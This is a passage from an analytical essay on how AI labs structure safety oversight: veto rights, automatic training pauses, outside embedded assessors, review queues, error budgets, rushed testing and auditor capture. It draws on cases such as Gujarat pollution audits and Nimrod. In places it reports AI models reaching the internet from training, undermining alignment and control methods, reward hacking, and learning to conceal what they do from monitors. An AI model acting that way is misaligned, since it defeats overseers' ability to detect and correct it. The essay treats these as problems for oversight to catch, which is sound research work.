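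Assigning someone to disagree has a clear advantage over hoping somebody will. Roger Boisjoly had to volunteer his objections to the Challenger launch, while a dissenter at Harrow would only be doing the job. But an assigned dissenter may argue without conviction. In an experiment published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that real disagreement prompted more original thinking than playing devil's advocate did. A lab could therefore choose a dissenter who already has doubts about the run.

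The training team must respond to the report, and then the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of the research department or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. Separate vetoes suit an organization that fears a bad run more than a delayed one, but they also block more good runs. If each of three leaders independently vetoed one good run in twenty by mistake, together they would block about one in seven.

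In practice, the three are unlikely to be independent. Two of the positions that 卜 names are in research, and OpenAI's July reorganization placed its safety teams under research too. The head of safety may therefore have to veto a run that their boss wants. A veto is much better than a right to advise, because leadership can't silently ignore it, but it doesn't protect the person who uses it.

After the run begins, monitors send alerts. Under OpenAI's rule, the affected run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert by its deadline. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the countdown continued because the top officials heard nothing about the engineers' objections. But a tired engineer can acknowledge an alert at three in the morning to prevent the pause and leave the investigation until later, so Harrow would also want a deadline for finding out what happened.

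The case can also fail while the run is going well. If someone discovers a new security flaw that undermines it, the guidelines call for immediately activating a plan to pause every affected run. That seems right, because the leaders approved the run based on a case that no longer holds. Staff should also be able to trace where a misaligned model has been used, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). A model that has generated training data or graded other models may have passed on faults that pausing its own run won't fix.

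Under the guidelines, the senior leaders in charge of a run are answerable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this. That gives the training side a reason to care about safety, which a veto held by somebody else does not. However, at the workshop recorded by the National Academies, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can encourage them not to report any. OpenAI would do better to judge leaders on how quickly and openly they handle incidents than on how few they have.

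### What OpenAI had put into practice

These guidelines are recommendations, although 卜 describes the steps as requirements. 凤凰网 and OpenAI's own introduction say what labs "should" do. Both Chinese accounts report that OpenAI had started applying the recommendations and expected to revise them, but neither specifies which steps were already in use.

By November, there was firmer evidence about the technical measures than about the organizational ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers its practices in research, internal use and release to customers. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI trains models in environments without an internet connection. The company's automatic stop for models that get online anyway resembles the automatic pause in the September guidelines, except that the staff's failure to act triggers the pause.

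OpenAI had also begun to produce written cases, since it agreed that month to let an outside organization read its "safety case documentation". The agreement doesn't show whether every frontier run had one, or whether anyone had written a dissent. The most informative evidence would be a case that leaders rejected, or one the training team had to rewrite because of the dissenting report. If every case passes on the first attempt, either the teams are extremely careful or the reviewers aren't adding much.

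### Outside assessors at OpenAI

The September guidelines also called for auditors to have enough access to verify a safety case. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their staff would do some of the work that Schuett wants internal auditors to do, but they would be employed outside OpenAI and have their own reputations to protect.

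The three groups have different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months within OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's methods for aligning and controlling them, and whether anyone could detect it. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the access OpenAI allows. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

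Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests and many records of past runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and will pay for computing and equipment but not for the work itself.

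Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if necessary. This connects people who can see the evidence with a body that can halt a release. The assessors can't stop a training run, so their influence depends on how quickly the committee reads what they send and what it is willing to do about it.

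Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other confidential information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee will get the complete report, so this restriction affects the public more than the directors. Still, the public won't see results from the internal-use stage, which is when OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved.

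Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, prevent OpenAI from removing a finding just because it is unfavorable. But if the finding comes from a conversation with an employee, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which is useful, but readers may learn only that something is missing and be unable to judge how serious it is.

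Critics compared the pilot with Sam Altman's September promise that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's statement an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

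OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to people who weren't on the list. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, so the critics are right about the promise, but it is less clear how much the gap will damage the results. Model access and thousands of records may be enough to check whether a test measures deception properly. Slack and unplanned conversations over lunch would probably be better for learning what the staff are worried about, and those are the main advantages of having someone on site.

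### How mixed structures fail

Banks used the three lines of defence widely, and some of them did badly. In 2013, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing Banking for Good*, its report on the industry's failures, that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people making money, and much of the system had turned into box-ticking. This verdict makes the model's popularity a poor reason for adopting it, though it doesn't prove that the model made things worse, because the commission was judging banks that had already disgraced themselves.

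Responsibility can blur even when everyone is competent and open. Suppose an alert arrives at Harrow on a Friday evening. Dana assumes the training lead has seen it, because the run belongs to the training team. The training lead assumes the head of safety will decide, because the alert is about safety. The head of safety is waiting to hear from Dana, who knows the model best. In a simpler structure, one person would have known that the problem was theirs.

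The local specialist can also lose power even when the organization chart looks balanced. Melissa Valentine of Stanford told the workshop about data scientists who worked closely with users but had less authority than others on their team, so they had to compromise on methods they thought important. If Dana can only object and everyone knows the center makes the real decisions, colleagues may treat her objections as a formality.

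Duplicated checks are easier to see, but managers may welcome them as a sign of thoroughness. A training engineer might answer the same questions for Dana, the central board, the dissenter and an outside assessor, using the same test results each time. Harrow then gets something closer to one independent check than four, and the engineer has less time to improve the tests.

The loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 shows the danger of checkers relying on one another. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, explained in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) how its safety case had failed. BAE Systems prepared the case, the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work. BAE left about 40% of the hazards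 open, QinetiQ supported the result without checking it properly, and the project team trusted them both. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for over 30 years.

The safety case made things worse by letting each group believe that another had finished the analysis. Without it, people would at least have known that nobody had. An AI lab is unlikely to trust a model because of a 30-year record, but it could easily assume that a model is safe because it resembles the last one. The dissenter in OpenAI's procedure would prevent this only by checking the raw records instead of reviewing how well the training team had written its argument.

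A lab can test whether its checks add anything by planting flaws. Suppose Harrow hides ten known flaws in a set of exercises and tells neither Dana nor the central board. Dana finds seven. If the board finds six, all among her seven, it has caught nothing she missed. If it finds only four, but these include the three she missed, the board is much more useful, even though its score is lower.

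## Can central review keep up with frequent releases?

A board that finds flaws Dana missed is useful only if it finds them before launch. Google DeepMind recently released a model about every twelve days, which leaves a board little time. But review doesn't have to be slow, because the time it takes depends heavily on how full the board's calendar is and how early the board starts.

### How a busy board becomes a slow one

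Suppose Harrow's board can finish five reviews a month and receives four. Submissions may still have to wait, because two teams may submit on the same day, one awkward case may take three weeks, and the board can't save unused hours from a quiet week for a busy one.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for the average time from submission to decision:

average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

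With a capacity of five reviews a month, the average time from submission to completed review is 1 month at 4 submissions a month, 2 months at 4.5 and 10 months at 4.9. The review itself takes six days on average in all three cases, and the rest is waiting. At five or more submissions a month, the queue keeps growing and there is no stable average.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that most reviews are short and a few are very long, and that the board takes one case at a time in order. If every review took exactly six days, the average delay at 4.9 submissions would fall to about five months. If the submissions were also evenly spaced, none would have to wait. Delays would be longer if launches bunched together after a competitor's announcement. The ten-month figure is a long-run average, which a board that started with no backlog would take years to reach. The exact figures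 therefore matter less than how steeply the delay rises near full capacity, which a manager may miss because a board that is busy 98% of the time can look efficient.

Because the curve is so steep, modest changes can help a lot. The table shows what several would do at 4.9 submissions per 30-day month.

| Arrangement at Harrow | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| One board, five reviews a month | 300 days |
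| The same board, working 10% faster | 50 days |
| Automated tests clear the routine 70% of cases | 36 days |
| Two boards, each with its own half of the cases | 12 days |
| Two boards sharing one queue | 8 days |
| Two embedded reviewers, each with half the cases and a third quicker | 6 days |

Sorting cases by risk helps less than one might hope. If automated tests cleared 70% of the cases and the board reviewed the rest at its old speed, the average would be just over eight days. But the tests will mostly clear the quick cases. If those took three days each and the others took 13, the board could finish only 2.3 cases a month, which gives the 36 days in the table.

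Two boards do better with a shared queue because neither sits idle while the other has cases waiting. This is a reason to centralize review that is separate from independence. But it assumes that either board can review any case equally fast, and an embedded specialist who already knows the model may be faster. In this example, separate reviewers do better than the shared queue if their knowledge cuts a six-day review to less than about five days.

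Any lab would find some way to hurry the board rather than wait ten months. The temptation is strong because, according to the formula, trimming each review from six days to about five would cut the average time from ten months to one. Hardly anyone would notice the missing day, and no single review would look careless.

### Approval boards in software companies

Many companies require a change advisory board, a committee outside the development team, to approve software changes before they go live. Some companies release several times a day, so software releases provide the largest body of evidence on whether central approval works at high speed.

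Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analyzed survey data from 2014 to 2017 for their book *Accelerate* (2018). They found that companies with outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures. Outside approval was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. They called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", in a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

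Forsgren and Humble also worked on *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, a survey of almost 1,000 people by DORA, a research group that Google bought in 2018. It sorts respondents' teams into four groups by how often they release, how long a change takes to go live, how quickly they recover from failures and how many changes fail. Respondents whose organization required an outside body or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures.

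DORA's explanation, which its data supported, is that approval makes teams save up changes and release them in larger batches. A failure is easier to trace when a release contains one change than when it contains forty, any of which could be the cause, alone or in combination with others. An approval board meant to make releases safer can therefore make each one riskier.

The survey is weaker evidence than its confident tone suggests. DORA questioned people only once, so the results can't show whether the boards or the failures came first. *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, published by Octopus Deploy, which sells release software, mentions that some companies introduce boards in response to a series of failed releases. Large companies also did worse in the survey. DORA blames both their heavy procedures and their tangled software, but the effects of the two are hard to separate. DORA also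 recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and friends of friends, so they weren't a random sample.

The 2.6 figure is also partly circular. Two of the four measures that define the lowest group are about speed, so a board that only slowed its company down would push it towards that group without causing more failures. For safety, it matters more that the survey found no link between these boards and failures. But respondents gave only rough estimates of how often changes fail, which could easily hide a modest benefit.

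The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial companies, examined about a million technology changes they made in 2019. It found that advisory boards had approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board hadn't rejected one all year. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, since teams may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the board sees them. But a board that never rejects a change should be able to point to proposals that changed because of it. The regulator also found that frequent releases can make incidents less likely and less serious, according to Kosli, another company that sells tools for managing changes.

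Central review can still have a role. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague on the same team check each change, with automated tests to catch common faults and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. A central board would coordinate teams, improve the process and decide when an earlier launch is worth more risk. *The New Change Management*, from the market research company Forrester, reports that good change management correlates strongly with service availability, but that sending every change to a board does not. The problem may therefore be treating all changes alike. DORA also found that people with a clear approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be in its best-performing group, which suggests that some of the harm comes from not knowing what the board wants.

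### What a lab can undo

These results may not apply to AI, mainly because software teams can usually reverse their mistakes. DORA counts a change as failed if it damages a service and needs a fix, such as a patch or a return to the earlier version. The best teams it studied typically restored service in under an hour. For failures like these, it makes sense to release quickly, watch closely and repair whatever breaks.

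This suggests a test for what a central board can delegate. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, described a version of it in his 2015 letter to shareholders. He compared irreversible decisions to one-way doors and said they should be made slowly, with wide consultation. He thought individuals or small groups should make reversible decisions quickly, but that large companies tend to use the slow method for those too.

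An AI lab has to be able to reverse the consequences of a release as well as the release itself. Harrow can withdraw a new version of its coding agent in minutes, but it can't take back an email the agent has sent to a customer's clients. It also can't recall a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make the model work) for anyone to download. Even a model used only inside the lab may have written code or training data that other models now depend on.

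The damage from a fault depends on how soon someone notices it. If the agent handles 50,000 tasks a day, a fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks will cause about 15 failures if nobody notices for three days. The team can apologize and move on if the agent put dates in the wrong format, but if it deleted databases, 15 customers may have lost data that Harrow can't restore.

Labs often limit this kind of damage by releasing to a few customers first. If Harrow started with 1% of its tasks, it would expect only one failure every 20 days. The early release would do little harm, but the team would probably miss the fault and might then release to everyone with false confidence. Gradual release is good for finding common problems but much less useful for rare, severe ones, so the board's time is better spent on those.

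A team could reasonably approve a change to the wording of the agent's answers on its own, but a central board should review new access to customers' databases, even if the code change is tiny. Some cases will be hard to classify because nobody knows what a new ability might lead to. If the team doesn't know whether the damage could be reversed, that is a decent reason to send the decision to the board.

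### Eight computer companies in a hurry

Decisions that stay with the board don't have to be slow. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied eight microcomputer companies during 1984 and 1985, when technology and competition were changing quickly. She and her colleagues interviewed every member of each company's top management team and reconstructed one or two major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product. Four companies took six weeks to four months to decide, and the other four took six to 18 months.

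The fast companies used more information than some of the slow ones. Their executives followed sales orders, cash, stock and engineering progress daily or weekly, and they averaged 2.5 operations meetings a week. A slow company, which Eisenhardt calls Omicron, spent about six months forecasting technical trends. The fast teams relied on current facts, which helped them notice problems early. Eisenhardt suggests that constantly following these facts also trained their intuition, so they could respond quickly to changes.

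The fast teams also considered several options at once. Zap, which was about to run short of cash, negotiated with several possible partners while looking into bank loans, venture capital and selling shares to the public. When its preferred partner pulled out, it quickly made a deal with another. Presidential spent nine months on a single option, and when that failed, it needed five more months to find a replacement.

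A safety board could copy both habits fairly easily. Harrow's board could follow test results during the last weeks of training instead of waiting for a finished report. The safety office could also prepare several options in advance, such as a full release, a release without access to databases, a release to 50 trusted customers and a month's delay. A board that can only approve or refuse may argue for a long time because both answers seem bad.

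Eisenhardt found no link between how quickly a company made decisions and how much power its chief executive held. The autocratic head of a company she calls Alpha worked alone on a new product for most of a year, and his executives then rejected it. The fast companies tried to reach agreement. If they couldn't, the chief executive decided, often with the executive most concerned. At Presidential, which waited for everyone to agree, one executive complained that consensus had given everyone a veto.

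Labs should be more careful about settling arguments this way. A computer company needs someone to break a deadlock over a product because delay loses sales, but a lab that can't agree whether a model is safe may be right to wait. Letting the chief executive decide also removes much of the protection a board is meant to provide.

The evidence that deciding quickly improved performance is thin. The faster companies did better on the whole, and one of the slower ones went bankrupt, but Eisenhardt calls the evidence "tenuous" because so many other things affect performance. She also drew her explanations from the same eight companies she used to illustrate them. The study is good evidence that companies can make thorough decisions quickly, but it doesn't show that quick decisions are safe.

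### What simulations say about speed and surprise

Real companies rarely face just one kind of change, so researchers have built simulated companies. *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules* (Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham, 2009) models a company trying to seize a stream of business opportunities, each represented by a string of ten ones and zeros. Rules fixed some of the company's ten responses, and it improvised the rest, which was like tossing a coin. It succeeded if enough responses matched the string. Improvising used more of its limited attention than following a rule.

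Davis and colleagues then varied four features of the environment separately. Velocity was how often opportunities arrived, and complexity was how many responses had to match. Ambiguity was how often the company misread an opportunity. Unpredictability was how little pattern there was from one opportunity to the next. In the more predictable setting, one of the two digits came up about 80% of the time, while in the least predictable setting both were equally common.

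The best number of rules depended only on how unpredictable opportunities were, not on how fast they arrived. When opportunities followed a pattern, rules could match it, and a wide range of structures did about equally well. When there was no pattern, a fixed response was no better than a guess, so the company did best with fewer rules. The range of good structures also narrowed, so small errors in choosing one hurt performance.

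If Harrow releases its agent twice as often but the agent changes little, the model gives no reason to loosen the rules, so Harrow mostly needs more capacity to apply them. But if AI models start behaving in ways that nobody has seen before, the same rules will catch fewer problems. Even then, abandoning rules would be a mistake. Davis and colleagues found that a company with too little structure generally did worse than one with too much, because improvising everything took up all its attention.

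The simulation has one serious weakness as a guide to safety. When an attempt failed, the company lost only the opportunity and the attention it had spent on it. It could survive many such failures, but a lab may not survive one very bad release. In the least predictable setting, the company also made some very large mistakes however many rules it had, even with the number that earned it the most. A lab in those conditions can't rely on having the right structure, so it also needs ways to limit the damage from mistakes.

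Companies also have departments whose interests differ. Siggelkow and Rivkin (2005), in *Speed and Search*, simulated companies with several departments, varying the companies' formal design and how turbulent and complex their environments were. In models of this kind, a company improves step by step. *Understanding CEO-Employee compensation dynamics* (2026), which describes its own version, explains that coordination matters because the departments' choices affect one another. Turbulent environments reward quick improvement, while complex ones reward searching widely before settling on a choice, so companies that face both have to balance speed with breadth of search.

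Siggelkow and Rivkin found that the effect of a design often depended on whether department heads could withhold options from senior management, control the agenda, veto plans for the whole company or act alone. Giving the lower levels more capacity to process information could even slow the company's improvement and narrow its search. At Harrow, for example, if the coding-agent team got three more testers but still chose which results the board saw, it could use the testers to build a stronger case for the launch it already wanted.

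Fast change doesn't always favor local decisions either. In *Organizing to Adapt and Compete*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2015) show mathematically that a centralized company can adapt better even to local conditions that its local managers understand best, and even when their interests barely conflict with the company's. Stronger competition, which makes adapting more important, can therefore be a reason to centralize. None of these models includes a safety team, so they are most useful for exposing bad assumptions, such as the assumption that faster change automatically calls for more delegation.

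### Reviewing vaccines as the data arrived

Drug regulators sped up central review in 2020 without handing it to the companies they regulate. A company normally finishes its studies before sending the European Medicines Agency a complete application. The agency then has up to 210 days to assess it, not counting the time the company spends answering questions. For COVID-19 vaccines, the agency used rolling review, assessing each batch of data as soon as it was ready.

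The agency began reviewing the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on October 6, 2020, starting with laboratory results while the main trial was still running. The companies formally applied on November 30, and the agency recommended approval on December 21, three weeks after the application and eleven weeks after the review began. Reviewers had already dealt with much of the earlier evidence by the time the trial results arrived.

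Starting a review early didn't commit the agency to approving a vaccine. It began a rolling review of CureVac's vaccine in February 2021, but the vaccine was only about 48% effective in the main trial, and the company withdrew its application that October.

Harrow could open a file for each model before training starts. The board would look first at the training exercises and the plans for containing the model, then at early test results, and finally at the finished model. This would leave less work for the last week, when pressure to launch is greatest. It would also let the board ask for changes while they were still easy to make.

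Rolling review is harder for models than for vaccines, mainly because a model keeps changing while a vaccine stays essentially the same from trial to approval. A version that is harmless in week three of training may have new abilities by week six, and some late adjustments take only a few days. Harrow's board would therefore have to repeat its most important tests on the final version. Rolling review saves the most time on things that stay the same, such as the security of the training environment.

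Rolling review also doesn't add reviewers. The European agency used it for a few urgently needed products and gave them a lot of staff time. If a board is already busy 98% of the time and starts every review earlier, the queue just forms earlier. Harrow would have to save rolling review for its most important models or hire more reviewers.

Rolling review also can't detect side effects that a trial is too small to reveal. In April 2021, after millions of people had received AstraZeneca's vaccine, the agency concluded that unusual blood clots were a very rare side effect. Trials with tens of thousands of volunteers were unlikely to reveal something so rare. Regulators found it because they kept collecting reports after approval, and they had the power to change their advice. A lab that speeds up its reviews needs the same kind of follow-up.

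### Rules that decide in advance

Some decisions don't need a meeting if the lab settles them beforehand. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones, Petoff and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google uses error budgets to resolve a long-running conflict between developers, who want to release new features, and the engineers who keep its services running. Managers choose a target, such as keeping a service working 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1%, about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, is the error budget.

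Developers can keep releasing while some of the budget is left. Once failures have used it up, they stop releasing and work on reliability until the service meets its target again. An example policy that Google later published exempts security fixes and the most urgent repairs. Automatic monitoring measures the failures, so the two sides don't have to argue about whether the service was reliable enough last month. The automatic pauses that OpenAI has described for training runs use a similar principle.

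The method also gives developers a selfish reason to test each release properly. If a careless release on Monday uses up 40 minutes, the team may be unable to launch the feature it planned for Friday.

Harrow could set an error budget for how often its coding agent exceeds its permissions. If the agent did a million tasks a month and the limit was one breach in 10,000 tasks, the budget would be 100 breaches a month. The central safety office would set the limit and check the counting, and the product team could release as often as it liked while it stayed within the budget. The board wouldn't have to consider each update, so doubling the number of releases would add almost nothing to its work. The central office would still have control, because the product team couldn't change the limit when it became inconvenient.

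Error budgets suit failures that are common enough to count and mild enough that a lab can tolerate a few. A budget for helping someone build a biological weapon would have to be zero, and the harm would already be done once a lab exceeded it. For dangers like that, a lab has to count warning signs instead, such as the times its own testers get past the safeguards.

A bigger problem is that a lab can't set a budget for a risk it hasn't listed. OpenAI's existing tests missed the failures that staff later saw in its long-running model, so a budget based on those tests would have shown no problem. Unlike a server, which can't hide an outage, a model can learn to conceal what it is doing, as Baker and colleagues found. An unspent budget could therefore mean that the model is behaving well or that the monitoring no longer works.

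Harrow could partly deal with this by holding a release for the central board whenever staff saw something serious that they couldn't explain within, for example, three days. Staff wouldn't have to predict the risk, but they would have to admit that they couldn't explain what they saw. An engineer with a launch on Friday could call almost anything a known bug. The rule would work better if a person outside the team could also declare something unexplained, and if someone later checked a sample of the "known bugs".

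### Shorter safety tests at AI labs

There is some evidence that labs have coped with faster releases by giving testers less time. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had recently had only days to assess new models, compared with several months before. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, while some testers of o3, due in April 2025, had less than a week. METR, which also tested o3, said publicly that it had relatively little time and that more effort would probably have drawn stronger performance from the model.

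OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is plausible for dangers it already knew how to test for. The two testing times also aren't quite comparable, since six months was the whole testing period for one model and less than a week was the time some people had to test another. OpenAI has added safety reviews since then, so the 2025 figures are poor evidence of how long it tests its models now.

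They are better evidence of what a lab can miss when it hurries. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Suppose a tester takes 60 days on average to find an unfamiliar problem, and has the same chance of finding it each day. The tester then has an 11% chance of finding it within a week and a 95% chance within six months. Automated tests can shorten the search for known problems to hours, but they don't improve the odds of finding an unfamiliar one.

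More testers can make up for some of the lost time. If ten people searched independently for a week, the chance that at least one of them would find the problem would be 69%. But their searches wouldn't be fully independent if they all used the same methods. Some problems also take time to appear, however many people are looking. If an agent only starts to misbehave on the fifth day of a long task, a three-day test won't show it.

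The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI said the versions it tested were basically identical to the final ones. That may be true in most cases, but someone has to check whether the last adjustments mattered, and that is part of what the testing is for.

Google has also drawn criticism for publishing its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it made the model available to the public in late March 2025. Google said it had tested the model before release, so the delay may have been only in publishing. Still, outsiders could not judge the tests during the first weeks of public use.

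Labs could make this dispute much easier to settle by recording the day testers found each serious problem. If testers found nearly all of them in the first three days of a three-week test, a shorter test might be fine. If they were still finding new kinds of problems in the last three days, the lab would have stopped too early, however many tests the model passed.

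## Do embedded safety staff stay independent?

When Harrow's review board was nearly full, two reviewers working inside the teams gave the quickest decisions. That speed is useful only if they still object when they should. Critics expect embedded staff to stop objecting after a while because of capture, in which checkers come to share the interests of the people they check. The best evidence on capture comes from outside AI and concerns pollution auditors in India, engineers at Boeing and risk managers at American banks. It suggests that who controls a checker's pay and career matters more than where the checker sits, though no study has cleanly separated the two.

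### How capture works

Embedded safety staff can be captured without being bribed. Suppose everyone on Harrow's coding-agent team, including Dana, gets a $10,000 bonus if the next version launches on time. Dana finds a fault that she thinks has a one-in-five chance of being serious, and checking it would take two weeks. If she asks for the two weeks, the whole team will certainly lose the bonus. If she lets it go, there is an 80% chance that nothing bad happens, and if something does, customers will suffer most of the harm. Even if Dana would never lie, the bonus only has to make her a little readier to believe that the fault is harmless.

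A manager can have the same effect without offering a bonus. If the head of the coding-agent product sets Dana's salary and gives the best raises to people he calls "pragmatic", she will soon learn that he means people who drop their safety concerns, even if he never asks her to drop one.

Dana's friendships with her teammates can influence her even if somebody else pays her. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Dana knows how hard her teammates worked on the release, and she hears their explanation of a bad result before anyone else's. Engineers confide in her for much the same reasons, so Harrow can't easily remove the friendships without losing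 what the engineers tell her.

Checkers also depend on others for information, and a checker who sees only what a team chooses to show will tend to share the team's view of the model. Unlike the other pressures, this one often gets worse with distance from the team, because an outside reviewer has to ask for logs that Dana can open herself.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest experiment on capture took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the most polluting factories must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Factories in the study's category normally hire and pay their own private auditors. The rules looked strict, since auditors who filed false reports could lose their license and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

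Even so, before the study, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. An audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors presumably never took those measurements.

The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a reformed system, which ran for two years.

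| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the auditor** | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| **Who paid** | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, about 45,000 rupees |
| **Repeat checks** | None that auditors expected | A random 20% of readings |
| **Bonus for accuracy** | None | In the second year |
| **Readings falsely reported as within the limit** | About 29% | About 5% |

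For the repeat checks, staff from independent engineering colleges arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the study, they also checked a sample of factories under the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

The ordinary reports were badly wrong. Auditors reported only 7% of factories as over the legal limit for soot and other fine particles, while the repeat checks found 59%. Auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading would pass without looking suspiciously low. The repeat checks found only 19% in that range.

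The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories that hadn't hired them. These firms behaved differently because their incentives differed, so it's hard to credit the improvement to better auditors joining the reformed system.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions from factories in the reformed group were 0.21 standard deviations lower. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator seldom took severe action against factories slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. The size of the reduction is uncertain because capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it, though the researchers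 had good reasons to think those readings were real.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they didn't randomize the bonus separately. Some false reporting continued after the reform. The researchers warned that the effects might fade over a longer period, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

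The auditors visited each factory for only about three days a year, so they had little time to make friends there. The factories could still get the reports they wanted because they chose and paid the auditors. Moving a lab's safety staff into a separate building would do little to prevent this kind of capture if the product teams still controlled the safety staff's budget.

### What a lab could copy from Gujarat

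Harrow's central safety office could assign specialists to teams and pay their salaries from its own budget, so that teams couldn't choose lenient specialists or dismiss difficult ones. It could assign specialists at random for routine checks that several people know how to do, but not for work that requires expertise only one person has.

Repeat checks would probably be the easiest part to copy. The office could have someone else rerun a random 20% of Dana's tests on the same saved version of the model. If she had slanted five results in a quarter, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would be rechecked. A saved model is in some ways easier to recheck than a factory, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, though a model's answers also vary somewhat between runs.

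The accuracy bonus is riskier. In Gujarat, it rewarded auditors for matching the repeat checks, whether the news was good or bad, which is much better than a bonus tied to a launch. But it could encourage Dana to focus on results that someone else can reproduce and neglect the odd episode she can't explain. A repeat check can't establish whether a model's strange behavior is an early sign of something worse. The Gujarat method would therefore protect routine testing better than the search for new kinds of risk.

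A lab would also need to give its specialists enough time to run their own tests. In the audit reform, the equivalent was a fee set at nearly twice the ordinary price to cover the cost of taking the measurements. At Harrow, a specialist with one afternoon to test a model will have to rely on the team's own results, however honest she is. Somebody also has to act on what she reports. Honest audits changed the factories that expected a penalty, so honest safety tests may achieve little at a lab where nobody with stop authority ever uses it.

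### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, can't examine every part of every design, so it lets some manufacturers' employees make certain findings on its behalf. In this role, the law treats them as separate from their company and requires them to act independently of it. They otherwise still work for the manufacturer, usually beside the engineers whose designs they approve.

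The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing, who dealt directly with the FAA's technical staff. After the FAA gave Boeing a broader authorization in 2009, Boeing managed these engineers itself. They worked in the same place as before but now reported through the company. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the lead administrator of the unit holding this delegated authority was a Boeing vice president, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

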